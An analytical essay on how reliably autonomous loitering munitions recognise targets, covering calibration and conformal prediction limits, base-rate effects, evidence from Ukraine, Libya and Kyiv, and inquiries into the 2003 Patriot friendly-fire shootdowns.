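The simplest safeguard is an abstention threshold, a confidence level below which the munition may not strike. It works if the recogniser's errors have low confidence scores. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, discarding the least confident 10% of answers on clean images raised the accuracy of the rest. On heavily corrupted images it gave no improvement, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence scores.

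Common fixes for overconfidence helped little. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images, normally clean ones. A constant of 2 would turn the 91% in the earlier example into 69%. Under cloud, temperature scaling still left an average gap of 40 points between the satellite models' confidence and their accuracy. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat. A more elaborate statistical classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

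*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same weakness in two studies of driving. Both set their thresholds on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in new conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that calibration methods that use only the original data overestimate accuracy elsewhere, and proposes estimating accuracy from unlabelled images of the new setting instead. A reconnaissance drone could gather such images before an attack, if the force has time.

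Some developers add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, which might measure how far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of its training images. Lehmann and colleagues think this more promising than relying on confidence, though they did not test whether it improves calibration. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that uncertainty and distance both differ from unfamiliarity, and that bigger models and more data don't remove the resulting errors. For example, a familiar lorry half hidden by a tree may produce an uncertain answer. An ambulance built on the chassis of a known troop carrier may be new to the recogniser and still lie very close to the troop carriers in its training data.

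A simpler check is possible for some conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can measure the surrounding light directly. A run-time monitor could therefore forbid attacks below the lowest light level at which testers had shown the recogniser to work, however high the recogniser's confidence score. This would have prevented reliance on all three detectors at dusk, but measuring light does not help with unfamiliar objects, such as a new type of ambulance.

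### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of classes that the developers can't yet rule out. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out the standard guarantee, which for an accepted error rate α is:

P(the true class is on the list) ≥ 1 − α, if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable

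Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when they are all drawn at random from the same pile. Suppose the developers accept an error rate of 1% and set aside 999 labelled vehicles that they did not use in training. They rank these vehicles by the confidence the recogniser gave to each one's correct class, from highest to lowest. If the 990th vehicle has a confidence of 3%, the software in use lists every class with a confidence of at least 3%, and the munition may attack only if "military vehicle" is the only class on the list. With confidences of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, all three classes are on the list, so the munition holds fire.

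The guarantee holds because a new vehicle from the same pile is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. On a new battlefield, the places are no longer equally likely. If snow pushes the confidence in the correct class below the 3% cut-off for one vehicle in five, the list omits the right answer 20% of the time, rather than the 1% that the developers certified.

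A change in the mix of vehicles can also break the guarantee, even if every vehicle looks as it did in calibration. Suppose 1% of the calibration vehicles were ambulances, and the method got every ambulance wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would be 1%, as guaranteed, but on a road where 10% of the vehicles are ambulances, it would be 10%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this effect by resampling a medical test set.

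Developers can calibrate each class separately, which protects against changes in how common each class is. By the same counting rule, a 1% guarantee for ambulances needs at least 99 labelled ambulances, and they must look like the ones in the field. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to families of distribution shifts, but someone has to specify the family in advance.

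When the shift is large and unknown, conformal methods can guarantee the intended error rate only on average over a long stream of cases, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. These methods adjust the cut-off as they learn which answers were right, but a munition strikes once and gets no feedback afterwards. The practical remedy is to gather new calibration images for each theatre, though very few may be available in the first days of a war. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability "all too common", and an opponent that repaints or replaces its vehicles makes them more likely.

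### Ten targets among a thousand vehicles

Even a recogniser that performs exactly as tested can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags. In a hypothetical example, a munition observes 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them lawful targets. The recogniser flags 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles, so about 20 of its 29 flags are wrong. If the vehicles appear in random order and the munition strikes the first one it flags, it will hit the wrong vehicle about two times in three.

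The developers might have tested the same recogniser on 500 targets and 500 other vehicles. In that test it would have flagged 475 of the targets and 10 of the other vehicles, so 98% of its flags would have been correct. Its two error rates are the same in both settings, and only the share of targets differs.

A tighter area can help a great deal, depending on where the planners draw it.

| Area searched | Vehicles | Lawful targets | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
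| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole area | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Half of it, chosen at random | 500 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 68% |
| Surroundings of a known military position | 50 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| The same surroundings after the targets leave | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |

Halving the search area at random halves the number of wrong flags, but each remaining flag is just as likely to be wrong. Restricting the search to a known position makes each flag more reliable because targets are common there, though it misses the two targets elsewhere. Once the targets at that position drive away, every flag there is wrong. The time limit in an authorisation also protects against misidentification, because intelligence about a position goes out of date.

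If a shift in conditions triples the rate of wrong flags to 6%, the share of flags that are wrong rises to 86% in the whole area and 25% around the position. A tripling is far smaller than the twentyfold rise in false alarms under glare.

Meeting a 1% limit on wrong strikes would take a much better recogniser. If it still caught 95% of targets, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 non-target vehicles across the whole area, or one in 550 around the position. To demonstrate the one-in-10,000 rate at the usual 95% confidence, testers would have to run the recogniser on about 30,000 non-target vehicles without a single wrong flag. Demonstrating the one-in-550 rate would take about 1,600, which is feasible.

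### Whether people do better

People also misidentify targets. The American research organisation CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers in an area of daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, shortly after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

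A machine might recognise targets better than a person because it has no fear and doesn't tire. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, recounts a raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another member blamed the delay in putting AI on drone feeds for the deaths of ten civilians in an American strike during the withdrawal from Kabul.

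Nobody can rerun either attack with an algorithm in place. Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reported in 2019 that the US military had spent at least 20 years on automated target recognition and that recent systems still had high false-positive rates. The Australian Army Research Centre found no evidence that putting AI-generated labels on what soldiers see reduces their errors, partly because few people had tested it.

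The record of how accurately people identify targets is incomplete too. CNA's figure is the share of casualties that followed a misidentification, not the share of identifications that were wrong. Soldiers may have identified people correctly many thousands of times for each such mistake. Manson says Maven's staff had no human baseline, so they struggled to say whether their algorithms did better than people.

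In some of the Afghan cases, haste may have mattered more than eyesight. A calm observer with another five minutes might not have made the mistake about the girls with sickles, though a recogniser trained on pictures of men with rifles could well have. Loitering munitions have an advantage here because they can keep watching without exposing a crew to fire, provided their software doesn't accept weaker evidence as the battery runs down. However, all munitions with the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of vehicle, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary more.

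A person and a machine could also check each other. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, if an operator rejected nine in ten of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, about two of the remaining eleven or twelve flags would be wrong. An officer in Kraus's review described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), and operators who work that way would probably not catch so many of the wrong flags.

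A fair comparison would give operators and recognisers the same footage, time limit and frequency of targets, in terrain that was new to both. The operators would work under realistic stress, and the testers would count missed targets and false alarms separately. Machines seem most likely to outperform operators where the target has few lookalikes, such as a warship at sea. Maven's developers have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that one drop of spray can interfere with tracking on a vessel with a single camera.

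## What munitions now in use decide for themselves

The harm a poor recogniser can do depends on how much an army lets it decide. Confusing lorries with rocket launchers may not matter if an operator picks the vehicle and the software only steers towards it, but the same mistake can kill people if the software searches alone. Outsiders have to use sales brochures, official statements, soldiers' videos and the damage a weapon leaves to work out whether its software only steers or also searches.

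### The 2023 survey

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) surveyed 24 loitering munitions with buyers in at least 16 states. Three were built to attack radars, eight to attack armoured vehicles, and 13 to attack soldiers and light vehicles. They relied on manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, and otherwise on press reports, other catalogues and social media. They also studied how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

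The sample includes some munitions chosen because armies had used them in combat and a few that never entered service, such as South Korea's Devil Killer. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what manufacturers have tried to build, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the munitions now in the field select their own targets.

Most of the manufacturers advertise a human in the loop, who watches through a radio link and can call off a strike. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. A UN panel had linked the Kargu-2 to attacks in Libya without immediate human supervision. Bode and Watts also found that since the early 2010s designers had moved from large weapons that hunt radars towards small ones for infantry and special forces. Fourteen of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and several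 manufacturers promote their products for fighting in cities.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation already appears to have weakened human control over individual strikes, and that an operator's approval may become "more nominal than meaningful". They want states to limit how long such weapons operate and over what area, to keep machine learning out of targeting, and to keep munitions that select their own targets out of populated areas.

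The brochures are good evidence for the change in design, since they show what manufacturers want to sell. They are much weaker evidence for a loss of control in combat, for reasons Bode and Watts give. Technical details are often secret. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down at the United Nations, so a reader can't discount every claim by the same amount. Outsiders don't know the rules of engagement, so they can't tell which advertised functions a crew switches on. Even for Harpy, the usual example of an autonomous munition, Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has used the autonomous mode in the field.

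### Harpy and Harop

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is still the clearest example of a munition designed to select targets without an operator. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes how it works. The crew sets an area and the radio frequencies to search for. Harpy flies there, circles, and dives on a radar whose signal matches, without anyone approving the strike. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack and returns to circling. IAI gives its endurance as nine hours. Atherton's comparison with a missile gives 2.5 hours, but that figure may refer to an older version.

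A radar signal is a narrower target profile than a picture of a vehicle, because a farm lorry doesn't emit radar. But a matching signal gives Harpy no information about who is standing next to the antenna.

IAI's Harop has the same advertised range and endurance and is only slightly heavier, but an operator directs it from its holding area, picks a target on the video and can call off the attack. Some analysts nevertheless say Harop homes in on radars by itself. Watts and Bode report both accounts without choosing between them, but they list only cameras among its sensors, which fits IAI's description better.

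The smaller Mini Harpy can attack a radar autonomously, or an operator can use its camera to approve an attack and can stop it up to the last moment. Recognising a Mini Harpy in a video of a strike is therefore not enough to tell whether a person chose the target.

### Jamming and the last kilometre

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason to move decisions from the pilot to the drone. A typical small attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio until it hits. If it loses its link during the approach, it usually misses. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025, calling these drones "highly susceptible" to jamming.

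Both armies responded with machine vision, which they had increasingly worked on since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The software stores an image of the target and follows it even if it moves, so the drone can continue after the link fails. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of a New York Times report, describes the Ukrainian Bumblebee drone, which works this way, and add-on modules that give cheap drones the same ability.

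In this arrangement, known as terminal guidance, a person has chosen the target. The software decides how to reach it and whether the object in front of the camera is still the same one. A drone flying at 200 km/h covers its last kilometre in 18 seconds, whereas Harpy can search for nine hours. The drone can't search a district for other targets, but in those 18 seconds the tracker can still make a mistake, such as switching to another lorry as the two pass each other, and nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside the target.

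Terminal guidance is enough when jamming begins close to the target. It doesn't help if the operator loses the link before seeing a target, which is more likely deep inside enemy territory. The drone must then fly to a place that planners chose earlier, search for a target by itself, or abort the mission.

The number of drones adds to the pressure. Newser also mentions Pasika, a Ukrainian product that lets one operator manage dozens of drones. If an operator has 30 in the air and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has 20 seconds to judge each target, without a break. Bode and Watts worry about this kind of approval, where a human formally approves every strike but has little time to judge it.

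Long-range attacks involve even larger numbers. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 5,131 launches that month of Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design that Russia calls the Geran. About 3,065 were strike drones, or 99 a day, and the rest were decoys. A drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no operator and selects nothing, because planners picked the building before launch. But it must track its position, so jamming of satellite navigation gives its makers a reason to add a camera and recognition software.

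### What "autonomous" usually means in Ukraine

Journalists and manufacturers apply the word "autonomous" to different weapons. Trench Art counts Ukraine's Hornet among "autonomous attack drones". Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the same drone as only partly piloted by AI. In a video that the Azov Brigade posted in April 2026, a red square marks a Russian truck as the Hornet's potential target before the drone hits it. The video is good evidence that the software can pick out a truck, but it doesn't show whether a person confirmed the target.

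The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has released combat footage of its module, which UNITED24 Media says lets small drones "independently strike targets" under heavy jamming. That phrase could also describe a drone that only finishes an attack its pilot began. The company chose which footage to release, so we can't tell from it how often the module works.

Most independent descriptions from 2025 support the modest reading. Early that year, an expert interviewed by GZERO Media called autonomy at the front "very partial", with separate functions for navigation and target recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and says human oversight of attacks is still critical. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale,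 according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

The scale has changed since then, and by July 2026 Trench Art was reporting that such drones were pummelling Russian supply lines. The operator's role may be shrinking too. Radio Svoboda (2026), in *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it, and now without an operator"), quotes an enthusiastic description of software that spots and marks a target a kilometre away, which the operator may not be able to see. An operator who approves a target they cannot see is trusting the software's marking. This still counts as human selection under the standard definition, but the operator would probably not catch a recognition error.

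It is also unclear whether some drones that carry a picture of their target choose what to hit. In late 2024 Ukraine's ambassador to the EU, Vsevolod Chentsov, said that Russia had begun equipping Shaheds to recognise an object resembling a power station while disconnected from a network. Planners have chosen the target if the software compares its view with images of one particular power station, but the software chooses if it is looking for power stations in general. Chentsov's remark is consistent with both, and Kyiv Post also reports an unnamed Ukrainian military official's view that the technology was "more conventional than it appears". Ukraine's statement that its drones used AI to find and hit Russian aircraft after losing signal in 2025 is ambiguous in the same way.

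### The "Terminator" test

The most explicit account of drones selecting people by themselves comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), he described a test from about two years earlier, in which his present company took no part. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. On arrival they switched to a "Terminator mode" and searched the area. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, adds that the drones had no connection in that mode, so nobody could watch or veto an attack.

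There is little evidence of what happened next. No video recorded what the drones attacked. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the testers concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. But shells or other drones could also have killed two soldiers on such a heavily contested stretch of front. Two months after the story came out, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still used the phrase "if confirmed".

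Even if the account is right, we could learn little from it about keeping a weapon within its authorisation, because a drone allowed to attack everything in an area can hardly choose the wrong target there. It could still have left the area, but nobody was checking whether it did.

Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off and says Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. Smith thinks the remaining step depends more on doctrine than on engineering, since Ukrainian drones can already navigate under jamming and match what they see to a target a person selected. This seems right about searching and striking, which the Swedish trial also demonstrated, but it is too optimistic about telling a soldier from a medic, which Smith himself calls the hardest technical problem. He suggests commanders will find it easiest to let map limits replace approval of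 each strike where they can assume everyone present is hostile.

### Kyiv in December 2026

The most recent and most disputed evidence comes from Russian attacks on Kyiv. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs. Nine people died and 47 were injured. The damaged buildings included four apartment blocks, the National Opera House and the German embassy.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, attributed the pattern to jamming, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Kyiv's defences disrupt both satellite navigation and radio control. A Shahed that loses remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until its fuel runs out, Beskrestnov said, but Russia used a different algorithm that day. The drones relied on their own guidance and struck essentially "anywhere". He also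 said that jamming can't bring a Shahed down or direct it to a particular area. On his account, then, jamming cut off remote control but left the city exposed to strikes guided by the onboard software.

Some separate evidence supports the claim that Russian drones can do this. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) cites research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the investigative firm Molfar, which found that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July to such a drone. Other Russian drones keep a person involved. According to thepublic.info's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones*, Beskrestnov himself says the Geran "Seeker" carries on alone once an operator has designated a target. A Ukrainian colonel told Euromaidan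 Press that an operator can steer the jet-powered Geran-3 in flight through its camera.

It is less certain that software chose the buildings on 2 December. Beskrestnov inferred it partly from how scattered the strikes were, and other Ukrainians think the same attacks were deliberate. According to Vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, has accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic sites. The military analyst Rob Lee told the newspaper that more frequent strikes on central Kyiv suggested Russia had changed tactics and was willing to take more risks. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate its guidance software.

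These explanations can be combined, since planners could aim drones at a district and leave the choice of building to the software. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need more than a map of the damage. They would need the recovered software, the settings for that flight, and a way to exclude damage from drones that air defences had hit.

If Beskrestnov is right, the strikes may also have been authorised. Commanders who set a drone to attack anything it recognises have permitted it to hit a block of flats. The software would have failed by the standards of Kyiv's residents while still doing what commanders had authorised.

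Ukrainian officials have said a good deal about autonomous target selection, mostly in Russian weapons. President Zelenskyy has warned that software may start to lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*), which implies that he doesn't think it generally does so yet. Comparable public statements from Russian officials are hard to find. Most of what outsiders know about target selection in Russian drones therefore comes from Ukraine, whose experts have the best access to the wreckage and a strong interest in how the world sees these strikes.

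### Limits known to be built in

The table gives the limits that manufacturers, researchers or officials have described. "Unknown" means that no clear public description seems to exist.

| Munition | Area | Calling off an attack | If it finds no target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy | Crew sets a loitering area | Breaks off if the radar goes off the air | The newer Harpy NG can attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area |
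| Mini Harpy | Crew sets a loitering area | Operator can stop it when in control | Unknown |
| Harop | Crew sets a holding area | Operator can wave it off | Unknown |
| Shahed types without remote guidance | Unknown | Unknown | Normally searches until the fuel runs out, according to Beskrestnov |
| Hornet and Bumblebee | Unknown | Unknown once the link fails | Unknown |

Harpy's loitering area limits where it waits. Radar signals carry a long way, so Harpy could detect a matching radar just outside that area, and Watts and Bode don't say whether it would attack one there. A commander who drew the 10 by 10 km box from the example mission would need to know this before relying on the box.

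Harpy aborts its dive if the enemy switches off the target radar. This lets the people under attack stop the dive, but it doesn't let the side that launched the munition recall it. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang reportedly also aborts when the radar is switched off, and can then continue to loiter for more than 500 km in case the radar comes back on.

Manufacturers sell terminal guidance because it lets a drone complete its attack after the link fails, when the operator can no longer abort it. A designer could program the drone to turn away instead, but this would lose the strikes that customers bought the module to save. The choice could vary by mission, so that a drone continues against a tank in open country but turns away in a town. Public information does not show whether any army does this.

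Public information is especially poor on self-destruction. The nearest documented equivalent in these examples is Harpy NG's designated ditching area, which is known from product descriptions. Trial results showing how often an abort or a ditching worked would be more useful, but they don't seem to be public for any of these weapons.

### Strikes that never happened

Observers see attacks, mostly those that somebody wanted them to see. Suppose a unit posts 50 videos, each showing a hit on a military lorry. The record could have come from software that recognises targets very well, from software that attacks any vehicle if no civilians were using the road, or from software that often makes mistakes if the unit left the mistakes out.

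As with the misidentifications in Afghanistan, known mistakes alone don't give an error rate. If investigators confirm three strikes on ambulances, the munitions might have had 30 ambulances in view or 3,000. The software would have attacked 10% of them in the first case and 0.1% in the second. A munition that recognises an ambulance and flies on leaves no crater and usually no video, so outsiders can't count how often munitions correctly held fire.

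Armies may already have some of the missing data. Smith reports that Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a dataset with more than two million hours of drone footage and millions of labelled military objects. If the footage includes enough ambulances, buses and farm vehicles, analysts could run a munition's recogniser on it and count how many of those vehicles the munition would have attacked. The count would omit flights after the link failed, because no video came back from them. To cover those flights, munitions would have to record what they detected and did not attack, and someone would have to recover the records from those that came down without striking.

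## Case reports of strikes outside the authorisation

An inquiry into a single strike can establish what the order said, which data the crew had loaded and who was out of contact, none of which combat videos show. The most thorough inquiries concern weapons with human crews, partly because the crew can give evidence afterwards. Most of these weapons are not loitering munitions, but a loitering munition could go wrong in the same ways.

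### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone had failed to get round a building near a petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

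The order behind the flight is not public, so Ukrainian investigators have had to reconstruct it. According to a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), they concluded that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. They also concluded that, once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. A forensic team, drone experts and military officers drew these conclusions from debris from the fatal attack and others in the city.

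| What the investigators report | What it suggests | What else would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was steering by radio | Drones flying to stored coordinates |
| A camera and a small Nvidia computer | The drone processed images on board | Software that only navigates |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | It followed landmarks | The same |
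| Code listing types of target | It could pick out an object such as a propane tank | Software that only corrects the aim at an object planners had already chosen |

It seems fairly certain that no pilot was steering the drone. Pilots can also steer some drones without an antenna, through a fibre-optic cable, but none of the reports mentions one. The evidence that the drone chose its own target comes mostly from its code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

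Only part of this account has been independently confirmed. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The accounts also differ on which drone's computer the investigators read. Kramer and Meduza attribute the unencrypted data to the drone used in the attack, whereas The Insider mentions computers found in the wreckage of other drones. If the data came from another drone, the intended target on 6 July was only inferred from similar drones.

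The inference is reasonable because the type was already in use there. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun deploying an autonomous Molniya on a large scale in the region. Ukraine says the tests began in May. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

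Most of the fault seems to lie with the people who chose a petrol station as the target, rather than with the software. If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have hit propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could easily have killed more people than hitting the wall did. A human pilot with the same order would have attacked the same place. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that the reason for choosing such targets is unclear.

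The software still made a difference. Its failure to avoid the building was probably a factual error, the first of the four ways of leaving an authorisation, though nobody has published exactly what failed. A pilot might have steered round the building, or seen people running and turned away, although one ordered to hit a petrol station might have done neither.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions can be correct, because people picked the place and the kind of object, and the software was to pick the individual object. If the drone was heading for the tanks, it was doing what its trainers intended, so the choice of tanks isn't evidence that it learned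 the wrong goal.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from two sentences in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). They concern an offensive that began on 27 March 2020, in which forces of the UN-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

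The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone while out of contact. The word "or" does not specify which weapon made which attack, and a munition that can work without a link may still have had one. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, says the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone harmed someone while acting autonomously (*A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a news report archived by News Sniffer).

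The panel also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", which the journalist James Vincent, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took to mean Haftar's troops. In the report, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to refer to them. Jack McDonald, another expert Vincent quotes, notes that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

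STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the munition acts alone and said that the operator fully performs its missions. But Bode and Watts found that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement is evidence that the autonomous mode existed, but it doesn't show that anyone used it in Libya. A visit to the site might not have shown which mode was used either, because, as Kallenborn told Vincent, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in both.

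The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as one of them. It didn't need to establish what limits commanders had set on each attack, and it didn't report any. The targets it names are enemy convoys and troops, which the commanders presumably wanted to hit. So even if a Kargu-2 did select them by itself, the case gives no example of a strike outside an authorisation.

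### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two official inquiries give a much fuller account of how the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Patriot batteries were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They nevertheless shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

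The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors.

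The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending jet could meet them. The battery also sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, an automatic coded signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. It received no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought these codes would have made the accident less likely, though they could not have helped if the whole transponder had failed.

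The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little idea what else was in the air. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

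US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but said the rules were also to blame.

The strike was a factual error, because a working transponder would have prevented it. It was also the result of a badly written task, because the Tornado met the description in the computer and narrower criteria would probably have excluded it. The battery had no role against aircraft, so a limit on target class was in force throughout, but that limit did not protect the Tornado once the computer had labelled it a missile. Such a limit would fail in the same way if a munition mistook a farm lorry for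 a military vehicle.

The F/A-18 case is similar but less well documented publicly. Another Patriot battery classified the jet as a ballistic missile. A Washington Post report of December 2004, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings. The dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators personally responsible.

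The Defense Science Board looked for causes common to these incidents. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the Board said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Links between radars, aircraft and batteries were so weak that a Patriot crew could be "very much alone". The batteries ran largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing from July 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had also atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

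The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The crew that fired on the Tornado already included a person who could decline to fire, but that person had a minute to decide, a screen showing an incoming missile, and almost no other information. More control would have helped little without the links and training that the board also wanted. Unlike a loitering munition, a crew that believes a missile is about to hit them also has a strong reason not to wait.

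### A friendly radar taken for an enemy one

In a third incident in the same campaign, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board. The battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then attacked its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the F-16 pilot may have taken the radar for an Iraqi one and "did the right thing".

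The pilot was authorised to destroy enemy air defences but hit a friendly one, so this was another factual error, though one made by the pilot. The board's summary does not name the weapon or suggest that a missile left its assigned target and homed in on another transmitter, so the incident can't serve as an official example of an anti-radiation missile homing in on the wrong emitter.

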